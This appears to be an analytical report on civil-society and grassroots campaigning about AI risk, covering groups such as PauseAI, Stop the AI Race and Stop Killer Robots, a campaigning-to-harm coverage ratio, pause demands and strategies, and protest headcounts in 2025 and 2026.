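# Civil-society and grassroots campaigning on AI risk: which groups act on which harms, and where coverage is thin

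## The campaigners, the harms, and what thin coverage means

Civil-society campaigning on artificial intelligence (AI) is the organised effort by people outside government and business to stop, slow or change how companies and states build and use AI. It began in the early 2010s, largely among disarmament organisations. By late 2026 it also included residents fighting data centres, unions, artists, parents, human-rights lawyers, and volunteers who want companies to stop building more capable systems. Some of these people oppose the same companies but agree on little else. Their campaigns mostly developed separately, each around a harm that mattered to its members, and nobody has divided the work among them. Some harms and some countries may therefore have many campaigners while others have almost none. Identifying these gaps is difficult because people disagree about who counts as a campaigner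 and how much campaigning a given harm deserves.

### Who counts as a campaigner

A civil-society organisation is a non-profit body independent of government and business. *Civil society organizations*, a glossary entry from ESCWA, the UN's commission for Western Asia, gives much the same definition but notes that some people also include businesses such as the media and private schools. The category is broad even without them. *Who and what is 'civil society?'* (Jezard, 2018) quotes a World Bank list that includes community groups, labour unions, faith-based organisations and foundations. The Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, therefore counts, as does Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that helps to lead the Stop Killer Robots campaign against autonomous weapons. Independence is a matter of degree, though, and the campaign's *About Us* page lists the city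 and the canton of Geneva among its donors.

A grassroots group is a campaign run mainly by volunteers or the people affected, rather than by paid staff. Pull The Plug, a British group that wants the government to regulate AI, describes its founders as "a small group of ordinary people". Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) gives another example, Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for fair treatment of the workers who label AI training data.

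Campaigns are hard to count when organisations form a coalition, campaigning together for a shared demand but keeping their own names and budgets. Stop Killer Robots has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, so it could be counted as one campaign or as more than 300. One of its leading members is Amnesty International, a movement of more than seven million people whose work is mostly unrelated to AI.

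Counts of organisations also miss people who act alone. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. When a system had hurt an identifiable person, that person usually began the challenge with a complaint or a lawsuit. Public-interest groups could also act for whole populations when a harm was diffuse or hard to trace to one victim. If that pattern holds generally, organisations matter most for harms with no obvious plaintiff, and a shortage of them is more serious there than elsewhere.

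### How campaigning grew

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Our campaign and call to action* (2013), they wanted a treaty to pre-emptively ban weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Several of the organisations had already helped to win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. By the end of 2018 the coalition had 100 members in 54 countries, and 28 states supported a ban, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a July 2015 open letter about such weapons.

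A second strand of 2010s campaigning concerned AI that companies were already selling. At Google, workers leaked details of Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to classify drone video, and then signed an open letter against it. Google's managers gave up the project. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, completed two studies in 2018 and 2019 which found that face-analysis systems from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and others were less accurate on darker-skinned women than on white men. By June 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had all said they would stop or pause their face-recognition products for police. The Rockefeller Foundation presents this as an early success for a group it funded. A summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* credits a wider set of causes, including non-profit research and advocacy, pressure from workers and investors, and the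 2020 protests against racism and police brutality. The wider account seems more plausible, since the companies changed course more than a year after the first study and during those protests.

Fear of losing control of AI reached a mass audience in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If that failed, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Besides extinction, the signatories' concerns included propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and the power of unelected technology leaders. A week after the letter's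 date, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later reached 31,810.

The companies did not pause. Pi and colleagues, who include the letter among their 43 cases, say this was because the harms still lay in the future, which made it hard to blame anyone for them, and because the demand went against the commercial direction of the whole industry. The letter was more successful at organising people, since volunteers who wanted an international halt began to gather online at about the same time. Their discussions led to PauseAI, a grassroots group with chapters in 15 countries by Shaastra's count. Later in 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days, with limits on AI in scriptwriting among their demands.

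In 2025 and 2026, many more kinds of people began campaigning. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that those most worried about advanced AI had until then mostly worked inside laboratories, ministries and think tanks. Some of them now turned to protests and hunger strikes. A September 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

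Opposition to data centres grew alongside this, mostly without reference to it. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, describes a movement winning in Democratic and Republican parts of the country. Two activists make a similar claim about "Americans from all stripes" in In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*. Both outlets sympathise with the protesters, so the breadth they describe needs checking against counts. Outside the United States, citizens in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam have protested over water and power for planned Amazon and Google facilities. In Britain, Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* found housing campaigners and schoolchildren among the organisers in October 2026.

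Transformer reported little cohesion between striking writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who study superintelligence. That still looks right for most of the field, though some newer groups try to connect these campaigns. Pull The Plug invited anyone concerned about AI to march through London on 5 December 2026, and its complaints covered copyright, surveillance, misinformation, public services and the environment.

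### Eight groups of harm

Comparing campaigns requires a short list of harms that does not simply repeat the campaigners' own priorities. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest inventory, with 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table below sorts harms into eight groups, which cover most of those risks but are based on how people organise to campaign. Each organisation is listed beside a harm it works on, though many could appear in several rows. For example, the AI Now Institute, a US research group, has a page that lists *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* alongside a statement on a Google monopoly ruling, a panel on stopping data-centre expansion and testimony to a congressional subcommittee on workforce protections.

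| Harm group | What it includes | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct or stop advanced AI; extinction is the worst case | PauseAI; Future of Life Institute |
| Misuse for cyberattack, biological weapons or fraud | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI as a tool | Encode Justice |
| Jobs and creative work | Lost or worse jobs; AI training on artists' work without permission | Writers Guild of America; Tech Workers Coalition |
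| Children, chatbot users and sexual deepfakes | Chatbots that harm their users; AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent | Tech Justice Law Project; #MyImageMyChoice |
| Surveillance, discrimination and automated decisions by the state | Face recognition, biased scoring, algorithms that cut benefits | Algorithmic Justice League; Privacy International |
| Weapons and war | Weapons that choose their own targets; military AI contracts | Stop Killer Robots; Article 36 |
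| Data centres, energy, water and minerals | Local and global costs of the physical equipment behind AI | Food & Water Watch |
| Concentrated power, elections and false information | A few firms or rulers gaining control; propaganda and fakes | AI Now Institute |

The table draws some boundaries differently from Slattery and colleagues. They file sexual imagery under fraud and manipulation, whereas the table puts it with harm to children and chatbot users because its campaigners are survivors and parents. They also keep autonomous and biological weapons in one subdomain. The table separates them because disarmament organisations have worked on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, while AI-assisted pathogens have mainly concerned safety researchers. The match between group and harm is loosest in the misuse row, because misuse is only part of the work of Encode Justice, a youth organisation.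 In October 2023 it joined the Future of Life Institute in asking the US government to license AI, citing both present and future harms.

A few risks fall outside all eight groups, including the possible suffering of AI systems, which Slattery and colleagues found in only 3 per cent of frameworks, and accidents among many interacting AI systems, which they found in 7 per cent. The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, so experts' lists have gaps too, and a harm can lack campaigners partly because few people have named it.

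What a list includes also depends on who wrote it. Can Simsek and Ayse Gizem Yasar surveyed resistance to AI in six areas, according to HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025): creative industries, migration and borders, medicine, higher education, defence, and the environment. Campaigners for a pause do not clearly fit any of these. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. That scheme clearly covers loss of control but has no clear place for threats to a village's water supply.

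### Coverage as a ratio

Coverage is the amount of campaigning a harm, place or community gets, relative to the size of the harm there:

coverage = campaigning ÷ harm

Dividing follows the ordinary risk-management principle that effort should be proportional to expected harm. A rare, mild harm with two campaign groups may be better served than a harm that affects millions of people and has ten. The ratio means little on its own but is useful for comparing two harms or two countries.

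The top of the ratio may be the number of groups, the money they spend or the actions they take. The bottom may be recorded incidents, people affected or experts' judgement of severity. These choices can reverse which harm appears to have thinner coverage, as the following made-up figures for voice-cloning fraud and AI-designed pathogens show.

| Invented figures | Voice-cloning fraud | AI-designed pathogens |
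|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups | 10 | 5 |
| Campaign money per year | $1 million | $40 million |
| Recorded incidents per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected damage per year, as experts judge it | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| **Groups per 100 incidents** | **1** | **50** |
| **Groups per $1 billion of expected damage** | **10** | **0.25** |
| **Money per $1 billion of expected damage** | **$1 million** | **$2 million** |

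Measured by groups per incident, fraud looks 50 times as neglected as pathogens. Measured by groups per unit of expected damage, pathogens look 40 times as neglected as fraud. If money is counted instead of groups, fraud is again the worse served, by a factor of two. The first reversal occurs because fraud has twice as many groups as pathogens, so it looks more neglected only when the chosen measure makes it more than twice as large a harm.

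The same problem arises with real figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on the 24 subdomains. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts each picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. The two rankings came partly from different people, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but picked their concerns from the whole list. A campaigner on emotional dependence on chatbots could cite the first ranking as proof that the issue is neglected, and a sceptic could cite the second to dispute that.

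Severity can be measured in more than one way. On a five-point scale, the five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so they would merit nearly equal amounts of campaigning. The same experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information. On that measure, false information would merit only about 60 per cent as much campaigning as dangerous capabilities. These estimates are averages of opinion with wide margins and cover a five-year period, so they are a better guide to rough order than to exact shares.

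Recorded incidents seem firmer, but they are also biased. Human extinction has not happened, so it has no recorded incidents, and any campaign against it looks excessive by this measure. Pi and colleagues drew on academic studies, news coverage and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and acknowledge that such sources favour disputes that attracted attention. Campaigners create some of that attention, so where nobody campaigns, fewer harms may reach the press or a database. Those places can then appear to have little campaigning because they have little harm, and a search for thin coverage can miss them.

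Claims of neglect often don't account for the size of the harm. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI-safety field. This claim compares organisations, not harms, and it comes from a former full-time grassroots organiser appealing for money. It may well be true, but it doesn't show whether loss of control gets less campaigning for its size than, say, algorithms that cut people's benefits. Thin coverage also doesn't prove that a new campaign would help, because a regulator may already be dealing with the harm, or a campaign may be unable to influence the people who could fix it.

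No single record covers both halves of the ratio, the amount of campaigning and the size of the harm. For campaigning, groups' own documents state their aims, surveys and directories give numbers of groups, protest counts and project trackers record actions, and funding records show money. The AI Resist List, a campaign directory launched in May 2026, covers only a chosen sample, and beSpacific's *The AI Resist List* quotes its makers as saying it is "not meant to be comprehensive". Case studies and court records show what the campaigning achieved, which the ratio leaves out. For the size of the harm, the sources are incident databases, estimates of the people affected and expert ratings. Polls measure how worried the public is, which is different from the size of the harm.

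## What groups seeking a pause say in their own documents

Most groups that campaign on loss of control want a pause in building more capable frontier AI, but they disagree about who should bring it about. PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty. Stop the AI Race, which marches on company offices in San Francisco, wants each chief executive to promise to stop if all the others do. Irreplaceable, a US group launched in August 2026, wants an immediate freeze.

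The groups' own documents are the best evidence of what they want and why they expect to get it, but weaker evidence of what they have achieved, because the writers are often also recruiting or raising money. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes explain PauseAI's strategy and appeal for funds. They write that people who joined a London march in February 2026 out of concern for present-day harms came to support a pause unprompted. Pull The Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI's British branch, still wasn't asking for a pause in December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic oversight. Some marchers may have changed their minds, but PauseAI's account probably makes the two groups sound closer than they were.

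### Who asks whom for what

In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most mental work, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

| Group | Demand | Whom it presses | Main methods | Harms behind its case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (global) | Treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI | Legislators, through voters | Local groups, emails to politicians, protests | Catastrophe and extinction |
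| PauseAI US | Pause on AGI | Public and both main parties | Protests, lobbying | Mainly extinction |
| PauseAI UK | Company heads' support for a pause, then binding regulation | Companies and Parliament | Marches, open letters, meetings with MPs | Mainly extinction |
| Stop AI | Ban on AGI | Companies | Blockades, hunger strikes | Extinction, mass job loss and others |
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Legislators | Private briefings, advertising | Extinction |
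| Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Companies | Marches between offices | Extinction, jobs, concentrated power |
| Evitable | Public action on AI's largest risks; supports a freeze | Public | Information, organising | Society-wide risks |
| Pull The Plug | Regulation and democratic oversight | Government | Marches, people's assemblies | Several present-day harms |
| Irreplaceable | Immediate freeze | Companies and Congress | Walkout, petition | Several, including extinction |
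| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Governments and companies | Open letters, statements | Extinction and several others |

PauseAI is a network whose branches do not all work the same way. Maxime Fournes leads the global body, which coordinates the national groups. PauseAI US has separate leaders and its own approach. Felix de Simone, one of its organising directors, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. He also wants to keep the issue from splitting Republicans and Democrats, as climate change has.

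The global body is stricter about its message and refuses to associate with general anti-AI feeling. But in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, on the forum LessWrong, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of PauseAI's recruits care much less about extinction than about other harms. The global body also runs a campaign that uses job losses to introduce people to the subject. The last column of the table therefore describes PauseAI's official argument better than its members' motives.

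According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, and PauseAI says they left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI. That November, the group reported one of its own senior members to the authorities, saying he had renounced nonviolence and tried to buy weapons.

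Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. Explaining the reasoning behind hunger strikes, he told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, but turning up every day and being annoying does. He now organises Stop the AI Race, whose main events have been one-day marches.

The positions of Evitable and the US group Humans First are easier to infer from whom they campaign alongside. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable in 2025 to inform and organise the public about society-wide risks. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) lists Krueger and people from Humans First among the participants in a March 2026 march for a conditional pause. Joining a march shows that a group finds its demand acceptable, though the group might have preferred a different one.

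Pull The Plug puts more weight on who makes decisions about AI than on the decisions themselves. Its *Let People Control AI* invited people to an open assembly after the December march to discuss the results of Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public study a question together and make recommendations. They could call for a pause, but they could equally call for better public services.

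Irreplaceable has the broadest coalition. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a walkout on 20 October 2026, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. The document accuses AI companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. To support the claim that AI could kill everyone, it quotes seven people, five of whom work or have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. The marchers also wanted Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

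Irreplaceable's model is the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. The organisers say that the United States and the Soviet Union then backed away from nuclear war. The two governments did not agree to scrap a whole class of missiles until 1987, and historians disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve.

### Lawmakers and cross-party statements

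ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. Its staff brief lawmakers privately and then ask them to support a public statement on extinction risk. The group does not hold demonstrations. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. PauseAI's branches do some of the same work on a smaller scale. Da Rui and Fournes report that the German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and that 60 policymakers signed the British branch's open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind.

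That letter came after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. PauseAI notes the sequence, but Google may have had other reasons. ControlAI's signatures are firmer evidence of influence because they show that briefings can get politicians to take a public position, but signing a statement is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

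The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, seeks signatures from a wider range of people. Signatories of its October 2025 statement against superintelligence include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon and Rice also signed the March 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the statement's call for a conditional ban on superintelligence and adds demands unrelated to extinction, such as preventing concentrated power and making AI companies legally accountable.

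These names show that prominent people in both American parties accept the demand, but not that the signatories agree on how to carry it out. The October statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public support.

### How PauseAI expects to get a treaty

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters have written to her about AI. PauseAI's plan is to change her situation in five steps:

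1. Volunteers form local groups and train new organisers, who train others in turn.
2. Members keep writing to politicians and meeting them, to show that some voters will remember the issue at an election.
3. Politicians who already agree in private find it safer to say so, which makes it safer for their colleagues.
4. Several governments adopt controls, and staying out becomes costly. Meanwhile, policy organisations draft a treaty and experts build agreement among decision-makers.
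5. A shocking event makes a treaty briefly possible, and a movement that already exists takes advantage of it.

The recruitment step has the best evidence. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil-rights campaign. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, rather than how strongly they believed in the cause.

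The evidence that voters' letters would persuade politicians is weaker. It includes a remark by Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told PauseAI that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. She may have meant it, but politicians also say such things to be polite.

The later steps depend on rival governments, and the precedents PauseAI cites are less helpful for those steps. Its *Theory of Change* points to treaties against blinding lasers and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither treaty required states to give up anything as valuable as frontier AI. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong movement behind it. They argue that AI needs a movement because companies and states have much more to gain by continuing. That is plausible, but the same incentives make a treaty less likely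 to succeed.

PauseAI (2024) set out what the treaty would contain. An international agency would have to approve large training runs, and governments would forbid training any general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its developers could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- it had more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
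- its training used more than 10^25 calculations;
- its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so this wording would now stop almost all frontier training. PauseAI also has a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any of these companies stopped, by choice or because its government forced it to, the whole industry would have to pause.

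Some readers of da Rui and Fournes's post worried about what would happen if the movement grew. One relayed an argument that PauseAI's organisers are not especially skilled politicians, so more skilled ones would take over any public pressure the group creates. AI companies might, for instance, set up a sham safety consortium, get it a seat on the body that licenses research, and use it to block their rivals while continuing their own work. As a precedent, the reader cited the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which was set up to restrain the railways, but which the railways arguably used to suppress competition.

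PauseAI replies that a precise demand and a tight structure make its campaign harder to take over. Its national groups must accept a shared charter, and the global body can withdraw their right to use the name. These rules should help if a local group drifts from the mission, but they give PauseAI no control over a minister or company that adopts its language.

### Testing the conditional pause

Stop the AI Race asks for much less. In March 2026 it asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit publicly to pausing if every other major AI company did (Stop The AI Race, 2026). By the July march, the demand covered every major laboratory in the world and required that the others stop "credibly". The novelist Sloan (2026) says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because the demand was clear and achievable, and that he would have stayed away from a march against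 AI in general. In March the campaign had not yet reached far beyond the usual circles, and the marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The theory is that a chief executive gives up nothing right away by making the promise, because it takes effect only once the rivals join. Each new promise then leaves the remaining companies with less excuse for racing. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) quotes Trazzi as saying that once everyone has agreed, "we can enforce this".

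Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that the promise is supposed to solve: AI developers increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can afford to slow down alone. Invented scores show how far a promise helps. Suppose that each of two companies values the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome for a company | Score |
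|---|---|
| It races while its rival pauses | 4 |
| Both pause | 3 |
| Both race | 2 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 1 |

Racing scores one point more than pausing whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2 points each. A promise to pause only if the rival does protects each company from the worst outcome, but each is still tempted to cheat. A company that secretly keeps training gets 4 points if nobody notices, and 2 if inspectors catch it and the rival starts racing again. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* points on average. An honest pause is worth 3, so with these numbers the promise holds only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheating.

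The promise does not specify who the inspectors would be. One possibility is outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed giving them the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has since let such evaluators in. They might well notice a forbidden training run at a company that cooperates, but they can do nothing about a company that keeps them out.

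PauseAI suggests checks that depend less on cooperation, including tracking chips, monitoring electricity use and inspecting data centres. It thinks the small number of chip suppliers would make this manageable, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI would complicate monitoring. Both may be right, since large data centres are easier to find than to monitor from outside for what their chips are doing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher also acknowledged doubts about whether some verification methods would work.

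A conditional pause starts as a way to get commitments without waiting for governments, but it would probably need governments to make those commitments hold. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say companies want neutral, government-backed checks that bind everyone at once. Felstead (2026) warned that an agreement among competitors to stop developing a product might also break antitrust law. PauseAI UK allows for government involvement, describing company heads' support for a pause as the first step towards binding international regulation (PauseAI, 2026).

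Companies have reasons to sign. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have petitioned the US government to back an international way of slowing development, so signing could please a company's staff. A pause would also preserve the current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. By the same logic, a company in third place has more to lose from a pause.

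Anthropic came close to accepting the demand in June 2026, when its research institute said it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Stop the AI Race replied that an expectation is not a commitment. Amodei moved further from the demand in September, when he said that pacing did not mean halting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

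A conditional pause addresses that worry because it would not begin until Chinese companies stopped too. Trazzi made this explicit in July by adding China to the demand. The addition also makes the promise easier to make and less likely to take effect. A chief executive who believed China would never agree could sign it, gain good publicity and keep building.

In September, Stop the AI Race asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. The request dropped the condition that had made the original demand attractive, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to stop work there while competitors elsewhere carried on.

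### Whether to work with AI companies

Pause campaigners also disagree with much of the AI-safety field about whether to cooperate with AI companies. De Simone, of PauseAI US, draws on the climate movement, which he says learned decades ago not to trust industry or let it set the terms of debate. He thinks some safety advocates wrongly divide AI companies into good and bad ones when all of them are in the same race. His executive director, Holly Elmore, said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that people who care about AI safety should not work for companies building AGI. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she accuses effective altruism, the charitable movement that many safety researchers come from, of lacking courage.

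ControlAI uses quieter methods but is also very critical of the field and its main funder. Stop AI has gone furthest, with one of its protesters taking the stage at an effective-altruism conference to call a speaker, who chaired Anthropic's oversight trust, a murderer.

Amodei argues for working from inside. He says a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in that practice. Safety advocates inside companies have also won computing power for research on making AI follow human intentions, according to Transformer. Those in government helped bring about President Biden's 2023 order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

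Some of these gains did not last. Donald Trump cancelled the order, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, according to Stop the AI Race. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own account of his company. The dispute is over whether a careful company slows the race more than it speeds it up, and he admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The campaigners have not shown the opposite either. If safety-minded staff all resigned, their employers might slow down for lack of talent or carry on with less caution.

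Stop the AI Race takes a position between the two: it opposes what the companies are doing but recruits their staff. *You should come to The AI Protest*, a supporter's appeal for the July march, tells employees that they would be backing an aim their companies already share in principle. It warns them that they may hear chants of "Quit Your Job", and argues that their presence would count for more than nurses' or artists' because they can say they build these systems and still want them slowed down.

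## Counts of marches, walkouts and boycotts

The largest protest so far for a pause in AI development, in London on 21 November 2026, drew about 1,000 people. Most of the others drew between 20 and 500. Headcounts help check groups' claims to be a growing movement, but almost all come from organisers, sympathetic marchers or reporters' guesses. The table lists the main actions of 2025 and 2026 that have a published headcount.

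| Date | Place | Organisers | Demand | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London | PauseAI UK | Temporary halt to advanced AI | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI UK | Google DeepMind to keep its safety promises | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | Company heads' support for a pause; regulation | 100 at the warm-up; more than 300; 500 over the day; "thousands" |
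| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Just over 100 |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Immediate freeze | About two dozen at OpenAI's San Francisco office |
| 1 November 2026 | Brandenburg Gate, Berlin | PauseAI Germany | International agreement against superintelligence | About 90 |
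| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | Treaty to pause frontier AI | "Hundreds"; about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Pull The Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and democratic oversight | "Hundreds" |

Attendance at the San Francisco marches fell between March and July. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, reported nearly 200 people in March, including academics and former employees of AI laboratories. Januschewsky (2026), in *KI-Proteste 2026*, reported just over 100 in July.

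In October KQED found only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office, but that turnout isn't comparable with a single rally's because Irreplaceable had spread its walkout across 50 sites nationwide, on a Tuesday. If every site had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been 1,200, more than the London rally in November. Some sites may have drawn more. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) listed seven universities whose students the organisers expected at the Massachusetts State House, though it reported the plan rather than the turnout.

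Hunger strikes don't fit in a table like this. Trazzi's 2025 fast outside Google DeepMind depended on one person turning up every day, so a headcount is almost useless for measuring how much pressure it created.

### Four figures for one march

The estimates for London on 28 February partly measure different things. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, wrote of 100 activists at a warm-up rally before the march. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers the same day. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull The Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, says his group's numbers tend to reflect peak attendance, not everyone who joins at some point. Both 300 and 500 could therefore be right.

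The figure of "thousands" is much harder to believe. It comes from Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), an account by a media volunteer for the climate group who was walking near the front. People inside a moving crowd see only those around them. Even Miller called his estimate of 300 "highly uncertain", because nobody at that location could see the whole crowd. PauseAI had as much reason to exaggerate as anyone and still published one of the lower figures, so attendance was probably between 300 and 500.

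The count for 21 November is less certain. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, gives about 1,000. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report from London by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, mentions only hundreds. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) repeats the 1,000 alongside PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest, so the figure may have come from the organisers. A crowd of 900 would make both reports roughly true. Mills gives only "hundreds" for the march of 5 December, which could have been larger or smaller than the November one.

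PauseAI called the February march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. That claim depends on excluding both Hollywood's 2023 writers' strike, which was about pay as well as AI, and protests against data centres. Six days after the July march in San Francisco, 200 to 400 people gathered at the site of a planned Google data centre in Kronstorf, an Austrian municipality of 3,500 people.

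### Is attendance doubling every seven months?

Miller (June 2026) wrote in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at the group's protests had doubled about every seven months. He expects the growth to continue. In his model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and these thresholds follow a bell curve. A few people are easily alarmed, a few are almost impossible to alarm, and most are in between, so as AI improves, more people pass their threshold, slowly at first and then quickly.

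The doubling time can be worked out from any two counts. If attendance rises from *A* to *B* over *t* months, then:

doubling time = *t* ÷ log₂(*B* ÷ *A*)

The count rose from 300 people on 28 February 2026 to 1,000 on 21 November, 266 days (8.7 months) later. That is 1.74 doublings, or one about every five months. Other reasonable choices of starting and final count give very different doubling times.

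| Starting count | Final count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (February 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 3.2 months |
| 60 (June 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 3.4 months |
| 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's half) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 3.2 months |
| 300 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 5.0 months |
| 500 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 8.7 months |
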